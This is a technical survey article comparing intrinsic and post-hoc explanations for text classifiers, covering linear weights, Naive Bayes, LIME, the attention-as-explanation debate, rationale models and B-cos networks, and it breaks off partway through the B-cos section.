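# Faithfulness and Readability of Intrinsic and Post-hoc Explanations for Text Classifiers

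## Text classifiers and two ways to explain them

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort customer reviews into positive and negative, file news stories by topic or flag abusive comments. To build most classifiers, developers collect texts that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The finished model returns a category, usually with a probability, but without a reason. An explanation supplies the reason, most often as a list of words, each with a number showing how strongly it influenced the output.

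Such a list can come from the model's own arithmetic, or from a separate method that changes the text and records how the output changes. Researchers have argued for at least a decade over which kind is more faithful to the model and which is more useful to the person reading it.

### From a review to a probability

A text classifier given the hotel review "The room was clean, but the staff was rude." first splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here there are eleven, counting the comma and the full stop. The classifier then turns the tokens into features, which are numbers it can compute with. A bag-of-words model uses counts as features, so "the" and "was" get a 2, the seven other tokens in the review get a 1, and the rest of the vocabulary gets a 0. These counts ignore word order, so they are the same for "The staff was clean, but the room was rude."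 Many bag-of-words models replace the plain count with TF-IDF, which multiplies the count by a factor that is larger for tokens found in fewer documents.

A linear classifier holds one coefficient for each token in the vocabulary, its raw weight, which stays the same from document to document. It multiplies each token's value by its raw weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = constant + (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

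The score can be any number, positive or negative. In logistic regression, the usual linear classifier for a two-way choice, a fixed formula squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Suppose a classifier's score measures how positive a review is, and its raw weights are these (invented for illustration):

| Token | Count | Raw weight | Count × weight |
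|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| clean | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| was | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| but | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| the | 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| staff | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| room | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| full stop | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| comma | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The token contributions in the last column sum to −1.6. Adding the constant of +0.2 gives a score of −1.4, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.20 that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it negative.

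A neural classifier starts from the same tokens but represents each one as a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector from the vectors around it, so "clean" after "not" ends up different from "clean" after "very". Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, tested the standard arrangement, which attaches a linear classifier to a pre-trained network of the BERT family and trains the two together on labelled examples. The linear classifier takes a single vector that stands for the whole text. It does the same kind of arithmetic as above, but its input values no longer belong to particular words. The alternative is to prompt a large language model for the label. On four standard datasets, the BERT-type classifiers matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet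 4.5 at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost, though newer models have since overtaken those two. Valdes Gonzalez also notes that commercial language models tend to return little more than the label, which leaves no comparable score to break down.

Bag-of-words models are still used. Roszczyk et al. (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization*, call logistic regression a common baseline in industrial systems, where speed and transparency often come first. Bag-of-words models are sometimes only slightly less accurate than neural ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a TF-IDF classifier with a pre-trained neural encoder on identical training rows. The encoder led by 21.1 percentage points with 5% of the rows, but by only 0.9 with all of them, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. *Baszta* (2026),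 on a safety classifier for Polish text, reports scores of 0.868 out of 1 for the bag-of-words model and 0.911 for the neural one when the test texts resembled the training texts. On texts from another source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. Someone who wants a model whose arithmetic can be inspected may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing bag-of-words when individual words strongly indicate the label and labelled data is plentiful.

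### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations

An intrinsic explanation consists of quantities the model itself uses to reach its prediction. The table above is one example. The model sums only the products in the table and the constant, so anyone with the table can recompute the prediction by hand. The table can be shortened to a list of its largest entries: "rude" −2.1, "clean" +1.2, "was" −0.6. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, makes the same kind of list for film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, multiplying each token's TF-IDF value by its raw weight. Patil then compares these lists with the explanations a language model writes about the same texts.

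A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The best-known such method for text is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME deletes random words from the text, runs the model on each shortened version and fits a simple linear model, the surrogate model, to the predictions. Its output is a short list of words with their coefficients in the surrogate model.

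For the hotel review and the invented weights, that list would be close to "rude" −0.4, "clean" +0.2, "was" −0.1. The order matches the intrinsic list, but the units differ. LIME's figures are on the probability scale, so −0.4 means that, across the cut-up versions of the review, the presence of "rude" lowers the probability of a positive label by roughly 40 percentage points. Many people will find that easier to understand than −2.1 on a scale with no natural unit. However, −2.1 is exact, while −0.4 is an estimate that shifts a little with each random draw. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a neural network that has no table of word weights. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's continued popularity to this generality and to its speed.

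Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe intrinsic and post-hoc explanation as rival schools. Researchers in the intrinsic school hold that only models designed to be explained can be explained faithfully, and that such models can perform as well as opaque ones. Researchers in the post-hoc school hold that opaque models can be explained too, even if doing so is hard, and that they will suit a wider range of tasks. Madsen and colleagues criticize both schools. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that they claim are faithful, but later tests contradict those claims. Intrinsic designs for neural networks often constrain one part of the network and leave the rest opaque, so they reveal only part of the computation. This last criticism doesn't apply to a linear bag-of-words classifier, because the weights and the constant are the whole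 model.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is harmful to confuse the different qualities people praise in explanations. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, which for a classifier means whatever determined its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They also name readability, which other authors call human-interpretability, but say little more about it. Readability is how easily a person can understand an explanation and say what it means. For example, a list that gives "Tuesday" as the top reason for classifying a hotel review as negative is readable but implausible. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,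 makes the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

Readability can be measured. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recorded how long people took to answer, whether they were right and how hard they found the rules to use. Newly defined concepts in the rules affected performance more than repeated terms did, so the kind of complexity matters as well as the amount.

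*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) gives a decision tree as an example of an explanation that is faithful but unreadable. The tree is a branching series of questions that follows an opaque model as closely as its form allows, but it is 40 questions deep, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind. Cutting off everything below the tenth level makes the tree readable but less faithful.

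Linear classifiers have the same problem. The hotel table is short because the review is short, but a classifier with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 raw weights, and a long document can use hundreds of them. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they could inspect every weight. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, went further and argued that linear models are not inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a linear model with many inputs.

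Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, one component of a system makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates a sentence to justify it. For the hotel review, the sentence might be "the guest complains about the staff". A person would write much the same, but nothing ties the sentence to the classifier's computation. It could have been identical even if the classifier had relied on "but" and "was". Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning. They think this combination of plausibility and unfaithfulness may be the worst of all.

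Large language models have made the problem common, because users can ask the model for its reasons. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge these self-explanations to be highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. They argue that a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran. They also criticize explanations that are faithful but too technical for anyone to act on.

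An explanation that looks wrong is hard to judge. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a sentiment classifier whose explanation gives "the" and "a" as the main reasons for its prediction, rather than "awesome" and "great". We can't tell from the list alone whether the classifier really relies on those function words, because of some accident in the training data, or relies on the sensible words and the explanation is unfaithful. Such lists are common enough in practice. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) found "no", "and", numbers and underscores among the tokens LIME most often selected as important for a neural classifier of hospital discharge summaries.

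Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs on which the explanation doesn't match the model. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

### Access, faithfulness and use

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking by the same tests as any post-hoc method. They reject the argument that intrinsic explanations must be faithful because their numbers come straight from the model's computation. A reader who takes one of these numbers for the importance of a word can still be wrong, even though the number is part of the computation. Does access to a model's own quantities guarantee a faithful explanation, and can a person use that explanation?

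Researchers can evaluate explanations in several ways. They can derive mathematically what a raw weight or a LIME coefficient must equal for a given type of model, or inspect a trained model's vocabulary to see which tokens carry the large weights. They can also plant a token that decides the label and check whether an explanation picks it out. Deletion tests remove the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes; *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies a version of them to legal texts. Comparing the word lists that different methods produce for one text reveals disagreement, but not which list is right. Other studies test explanations with people. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict how a detector of fake hotel reviews would respond and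 to edit reviews to lower its confidence. However, success with people is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, even though they would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

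## What the weights of a linear classifier show

A linear classifier's score is a constant (also called the intercept or bias) plus the contribution of every token, which is the token's raw weight multiplied by its value. The table for the hotel review therefore adds up exactly to the classifier's score, and nothing in it has to be estimated. A token absent from the document has a value of 0, so it contributes nothing, however large its raw weight.

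### Raw weights and contributions

In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example of classifying a short film review with six features. Most of the features are broader than single words, but the arithmetic is the same as for single words.

| Feature | Value | Raw weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words from a list of positive words | 3 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
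| Number of words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | +0.7 | +2.933 |

The contributions sum to 0.733. Adding the constant of 0.1 gives a score of 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The exclamation mark has the third-largest raw weight but contributes nothing, because the review doesn't contain one. Length has the second-smallest raw weight, yet only the counts of positive and negative words contribute more.

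A linear classifier gives a token the same weight in every text, so the raw weight alone doesn't show how much the token contributes to one text's score. To find the relevant words in a document, *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) therefore splits the document's score into each word's contribution. To summarize a whole class, the scikit-learn tutorial *Classification of text documents using sparse features* multiplies each raw weight by the token's average TF-IDF value in the training texts, so a token that rarely occurs ranks low even if its raw weight is large.

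Raw weights also depend on units. If a developer divides every count by ten, the classifier needs weights ten times as large to produce the same scores, but the contributions stay the same. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* gives an example using a model of wages in a 1985 survey of 534 people. Union membership looks most important by raw weight, but age, experience and education are the most influential features once the weights are on a common scale. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, treats the magnitude of a linear weight as a direct indication of its contribution, which is safe only when the features vary over similar ranges.

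Contributions also depend on the choice of baseline, which here is the token's absence. Centred contributions use the token's average value instead, which shifts amounts between the tokens and the constant but leaves the score unchanged.

### Naive Bayes and additive models

Naive Bayes also scores a text by adding up token weights. It estimates how often each token occurs in the texts of each class, adding a small constant to every count so that no estimate is zero. With two classes, a token's raw weight is the logarithm of its frequency in one class minus the logarithm of its frequency in the other. If "refund" made up 0.4% of the tokens in complaints and 0.1% of those in other messages, each occurrence would add ln 4, about 1.39, to the score for "complaint". Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) point out in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that the resulting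 equation has the same form as that of logistic regression. The two models differ in how they calculate the weights.

That difference matters when words occur together, because Naive Bayes sets each weight as if the words were independent. Rennie and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. Each mention of "San Francisco" counts twice, once for "San" and once for "Francisco". If all three words have equal weight, a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times scores 5 for Boston and 6 for San Francisco, so the classifier wrongly labels it as San Francisco. The table of contributions would still account for that score perfectly and would show the double counting. Logistic regression learns all its weights jointly, so correlated features don't count double (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*).

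Additive models keep the sum but replace each product with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(value₁) + f₂(value₂) + …

In an additive model, the first "excellent" in a review might add 1.0 and the second only 0.3. The token has no single raw weight, but its contribution is still exact: the height of its curve at the token's value. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that additive models can outperform linear ones, and that they keep much of the interpretability of linear models because they leave out interactions between features. An interaction, such as a special effect of "not" before "good", would belong to both words, with no obvious way to divide it between them.

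### From the score to the probability

Contributions add up on the scale of the score, but people usually see a probability. The formula that converts the score to a probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so equal contributions can change the probability by very different amounts. For example, a contribution of +2.0 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.993.

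The odds are the probability of the class divided by the probability of the alternative. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 2.0 to the score always multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. In the first case the odds go from 1 to about 7.4, and in the second from 19 to about 140.

As a result, a word does not change the probability by a fixed amount. In the hotel review, "rude" contributes −2.1 to the sum. This lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.55 to 0.13 if the word is added to the constant alone, and from 0.67 to 0.20 if it is added after all the other words. Neither figure is more correct, so a list of contributions in percentage points needs a rule for choosing between them.

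With more than two classes, the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. ELI5 is a package that displays classifiers' weights. Its tutorial *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* trains logistic regression on posts from four online discussion groups, about atheism, Christianity, medicine and computer graphics. For a post about kidney stones, the contributions to the medicine score sum to +8.958 and the constant is −5.013, which gives a score of 3.945 and a probability of 0.989. After the tutorial removes headers and signatures and retrains the classifier, the same post gets a medicine score of 0.031. The two-way formula would give a probability of 0.51, but the classifier gives 0.732 because it divides the formula's result for each group by the total for all four. Part of the 0.732 therefore comes from words that count against the other three groups, and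 a list of contributions to the medicine score leaves those effects out.

### How correlated words share weight

Suppose "customer" and "service" always occur together in the training texts, once each, and the pair should add 2.0 to the score. Any two weights that sum to 2.0 give identical predictions on those texts, so accuracy doesn't determine how to divide the total. Training usually minimizes the errors plus a penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from fitting chance patterns in the data and can also determine the division. The two common penalties are the sum of the squared weights and the sum of their absolute values.

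| Weight of "customer" | Weight of "service" | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The squared penalty is lowest for the equal split, while the absolute-value penalty is the same for all three. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for linear regression in general. A strictly convex penalty, such as the squared one, gives identical features identical weights. Under the absolute-value penalty, which the lasso uses, every split without opposite signs is equally good. The same argument applies to classifiers, because their predictions also depend only on the sum of the identical features' weights. Zou and Hastie also show that when the penalty includes a squared term, two nearly identical features get nearly equal weights.

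When words that occur together share weight, the order of the list changes. If "refund" has a weight of 1.2 and occurs once, it ranks above both "customer" and "service", even though the phrase "customer service" adds 2.0. The list correctly shows which single word has the largest coefficient, but a reader could easily conclude that "refund" affects the classifier's score more than "customer service" does.

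How the weight is split between "customer" and "service" affects the score of any text that contains only one of the two words. In a message containing "customer" but not "service", the three versions of the model in the table add 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 to the score, although all three give the same score to every training text. A word's weight is therefore a reliable guide to how this classifier will treat the word, but a poor measure of how important the word is outside the model.

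Even the sign of a weight can mislead. *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* (2015) warns that when two closely related phrases are both associated with the positive class, one may have a negative weight that only offsets the other's positive weight. For example, a complaint detector might give "refund" a weight of +3 and "refund policy" a weight of −1. A message containing "refund policy" also contains "refund", so the two weights add up to +2. Such messages may be complaints more often than the average message, and the negative weight means only that they are complaints less often than other messages about refunds.

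The scikit-learn wage model has the same problem with age and experience, which rise together. With almost no penalty, the two weights had opposite signs, and which one was positive changed from sample to sample. A stronger squared penalty made both weights positive, smaller and more stable, with about the same predictive accuracy. The lasso dropped one of the two features, and its weights for the pair still varied a lot between samples.

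One remedy is to measure importance in a second way. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) trains logistic regression on 14 features of writing style and reports the average size of each coefficient. It also shuffles one feature's values in the training data, retrains the classifier and records how much accuracy falls. The two measures would give very different results for "customer" and "service". Each word has a coefficient of 1.0, but shuffling either one would not reduce accuracy as long as the two words still appear together in new texts, because the retrained model could give the other word the full weight of 2.0.

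### Rudin's argument and Lipton's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) argues for using interpretable models where decisions seriously affect people. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

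An explanation could agree with a model on every output and still be unfaithful, since it might use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, with race among the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. The problem is the same as with "customer" and "service", except that here the correlated features may be in different models.

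Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, but limits the argument mainly to structured data with meaningful features. Word counts arguably qualify, though the neural encoder's 21-point lead when labelled rows were scarce shows that an interpretable text classifier can be less accurate.

Two years before Rudin, Lipton raised the main difficulty with applying this argument to a large linear model. Lipton distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input and weight has an intuitive meaning. The third meaning applies to the training procedure, which is transparent if we can prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution. A linear model with very many inputs isn't simulatable, and one with heavily engineered features isn't decomposable.

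ELI5's classifier has 35,788 word weights for each discussion group. Reading one group's weights at one per second would take about ten hours. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* claims that a linear regression is always simulatable, which is hard to defend given these numbers. But Lipton mentions a second version of simulatability, which depends on the work needed for one prediction instead of the size of the model. The classifier is much easier to simulate by that standard, since a post with 80 different words needs at most 80 products per group. Lipton's third kind of transparency is less certain, because the lasso has no unique solution when two words always occur together.

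Rudin's claim of faithfulness holds for the full table, which people rarely see. Suppose a document has 300 different tokens and the constant is 0. The ten largest contributions total +3.0, and the other 290 average −0.02 each, or −5.8 together. The score is −2.8, and the probability of the positive class is about 0.06. Every number in a list of the top ten would be correct, but the list would suggest the positive class when the classifier predicts the negative one. Adding the line "all other tokens: −5.8" would fix this and barely affect readability. Readers still wouldn't know which tokens make up the −5.8, but they would know that the list omits most of the evidence.

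Rudin and Lipton disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin says an interpretable model is usually restricted in form so that it is useful to someone, and a classifier with 35,788 weights may not meet that standard. Rudin's example of a good linear model predicts rearrest from five conditions about age and past arrests, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A small table converts the total into a risk, such as 50.0% for 1 point or 88.1% for 3 points, so anyone can check the calculation by hand.

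Limiting a text classifier to a handful of words usually means setting most weights to zero, as the lasso does, which makes the choice among correlated words unstable. Rudin sees an advantage in this, because if many models are equally accurate, an expert can pick the one that is easiest to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a good reason to prefer a model, but choosing on that basis makes the selected words even weaker evidence about the subject matter.

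### Language, causes and labels

The decomposition exactly explains the classifier's score, but nothing beyond it. In ELI5's tutorial, before the headers were removed, the largest weights for atheism belonged to "mathew" and "keith", ahead of "atheism". The scikit-learn classifier, trained on posts from the same collection, had "caltech" among its top five words for atheism because the address of a frequent poster called Keith appeared in many messages. These weights were faithful to the classifiers and showed that they relied on words that identified people as well as words related to the topic. They are not findings about the vocabulary of atheism. Removing the headers and signatures in the ELI5 tutorial lowered accuracy from 0.891 to 0.852, but according to the tutorial, the lower figure is a fairer test.

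Conclusions about the labels also require a fairly accurate classifier. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* warns that its word lists are otherwise meaningless. An inaccurate classifier's contributions still sum to its score, but they reveal little about what separates the classes.

A model's accuracy is not enough to support conclusions about causes. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He describes another model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment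 that had lowered their risk.

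## What neural classifiers expose

A linear classifier's score is a sum of token contributions, but a neural classifier mixes its tokens' vectors in every layer, so by the end no number depends only on a single token such as "rude". Developers can still read out many intermediate quantities, and researchers have proposed several of them as explanations. How well such a quantity explains a prediction depends on whether the classifier uses it to compute that prediction and how much of the result it leaves out.

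### Attention weights and hidden states

Attention is a step in which a network averages vectors, using weights that it calculates anew for each text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined a design that was common at the time. An encoder first converts the n tokens of a text into n hidden states, which are vectors h₁ to hₙ. A small learned function then gives each hidden state a number sₜ, and the classifier computes:

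αₜ = e^(sₜ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

score = θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ)

The α values are the attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1. θ is a vector of learned output weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The second line can also take this form:

score = α₁(θ · h₁) + α₂(θ · h₂) + … + αₙ(θ · hₙ)

Attention weights enter the prediction, but each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by θ · h. Suppose "clean" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a θ · h of +0.5, while "rude" has 0.3 and −6.0. Their positions contribute +0.3 and −1.8. A display of the attention weights would make "clean" look twice as important as "rude", although the position of "rude" contributes six times as much, in the opposite direction.

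Even the full product belongs to a position in the text rather than to the word at that position. Jain and Wallace's main encoder was a recurrent network that carries information from token to token in both directions. The hidden state at "clean" can therefore contain information about "rude", and the one at the full stop can contain a summary of the whole review. A large weight on the full stop would show where the network stored the evidence without identifying the words it came from.

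### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare attention with two other measures. The gradient is how fast the output changes when a token's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out is how much the output changes after deleting the token.

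On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and the gradient and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, neither average exceeded 0.14. Jain and Wallace also tried an encoder that processes each word separately, so words are not mixed before the attention step. Average agreement between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification datasets, where this encoder performed about as well as the recurrent one. Much of the disagreement thus seems to come from the hidden states that the attention weights multiply.

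For the second test, Jain and Wallace replaced only the trained network's attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A different set highlighted "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. Mixing may explain this result too, because if every hidden state contains a similar summary of the review, averaging them in different proportions makes little difference. Jain and Wallace concluded that people should not use attention weights to mark the words "responsible for" a prediction.

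Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but rejected the second test, which substitutes different attention weights. A network learns its attention step together with its other parts, so the substituted weights don't come from a trained model. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights to match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could be one valid explanation among several.

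In the first of their own tests, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the network. On AG News, a collection of news stories, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. This classifier hardly needs attention, so it is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered more there.

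Next, they trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. On IMDB, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace had achieved a larger divergence by adjusting the weights for each text separately, but these alternative weights came from a working model.

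Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
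| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights were the best or nearly the best on every dataset, so they pick out words that carry information about the label. But this doesn't establish that the original network relied on those words, which faithfulness requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the alternative networks should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

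*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) measures the mutual information between hidden states and outputs, which is how much one reveals about the other. Attention weights remained related to this measure even in networks trained to have unusual attention. This supports using attention as a guide to which hidden states matter, but those states still have to be linked back to words.

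### Attention, gradients and LIME in one equation

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared the methods mathematically, using a simplified transformer with a single layer. Transformers, which include BERT, run several attention calculations in parallel, known as heads. In each head of the simplified model, a learned matrix V turns the vector eₜ of token t, which encodes the word and its position, into a value vector vₜ. The model's score is the average over the heads of

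w · (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ)

where w holds the head's output weights. For one head, the gradient of this expression with respect to eₜ is

αₜVᵀw + (αₜ/√d) × [w · (vₜ − v̄)] × Kᵀq

The first part is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of the change on the attention weights themselves: v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, and the matrix K, the vector q and its length d belong to the formula that produces the attention weights. LIME's coefficient for a word that occurs once is, for long texts, roughly proportional to

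αₜ(w · vₜ) − αₜ′(w · vₜ′)

where the marks denote the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a deleted word.

Both expressions contain the attention weight, which explains why the methods often agree to some extent. They also contain w, which a list of attention weights omits. If w · vₜ is zero, the token adds nothing to the score even if its attention weight is 0.6. Attention weights also have no sign. Lopardo and colleagues tried several methods on the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The average and the maximum of attention over the heads both ranked "popular" first, unlike every other method. All the methods ranked "questionable" highly, but only LIME and one gradient method produced negative contributions.

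Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods offer more useful insights than attention weights do, but they compare them with attention weights alone. Because the model has only one layer, vₜ depends only on the token and its position. The products αₜ(w · vₜ), averaged over the heads, therefore form a better intrinsic explanation, which adds up to the score apart from any share that belongs to padding. Their comparison shows how much an incomplete intrinsic explanation can miss, but not that post-hoc methods are better than intrinsic ones in general.

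A second layer would remove this option, because its value vectors would already mix information from several words. Lopardo and colleagues prove their results only for one-layer models and warn that the relationship between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper ones.

Developers still present attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this with attention weights over the sentences of a legal case, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention gives partial transparency. It also removes the highest-weighted sentences and checks how the predictions change, which directly tests whether the model depends on those sentences.

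### Rationale models

A rationale model restricts the words before the classifier receives them. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and keeps some of its tokens. A second network, the classifier, gets only those tokens and predicts the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola described an early version in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). If zₜ is 1 for a token that the selector keeps and 0 for any other, the two steps are:

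(z₁, …, zₙ) = selector(x₁, …, xₙ)

label = classifier(z₁x₁, …, zₙxₙ)

This design prevents discarded words from reaching the classifier directly, so two reviews that lead to the same selection get the same prediction, whatever else they contain. Attention doesn't guarantee this, because a word with almost no attention weight can still influence the hidden states of its neighbours.

Discarded words can still influence the prediction through the selector. Training rewards the two networks jointly for correct labels and short selections, and they can achieve both by using a code. For example, the selector might keep only "the" in negative reviews and only "was" in positive ones, and the classifier would learn to predict the label from those words. The rationale for the hotel review would then be "the", even though the selector's choice was based on "rude".

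If the classifier can distinguish positions, the choice of one token out of eleven can convey up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. A two-way label takes only one bit, so a single token is enough to encode it, and a penalty on long selections won't prevent this.

A rationale made up of stop words would at least look suspicious. The problem is harder to notice if the selector keeps "rude" whenever it has classified a review as negative. The hotel review also contains "clean", so the selector has to weigh the two words before it discards anything. The rationale "rude" looks sensible, but it doesn't show why "rude" outweighed "clean".

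Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, object that both parts of a rationale model are neural networks, so how the model selects words and how it uses them both remain opaque. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, Lei and colleagues evaluated their rationales against reference rationales. This tests plausibility, and a selector that makes the decision itself and then keeps a sensible word could pass.

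### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues instead change the arithmetic throughout a BERT-type classifier so that the score is the sum of contributions from every token. They adapted the method from image classification.

The method relies on the fact that many networks behave like a linear model once the input is fixed. A common step called ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For any particular text, this amounts to multiplying each number by 1 or 0. Consider a network with two layers, whose matrices are M₁ and M₂ and whose bias terms, the constants that the layers add, are b₁ and b₂. If G(x) is a matrix holding the ones and zeros for text x, the output is:

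f(x) = M₂G(x)(M₁x + b₁) + b₂

f(x) = [M₂G(x)M₁]x + [M₂G(x)b₁ + b₂]

The first bracket is a matrix W(x) and the second is a constant b(x), so f(x) = W(x)x + b(x). Adding layers makes the brackets longer but keeps the same form. Attention also fits this form, because its weights are ordinary numbers once the network has computed them for the text.

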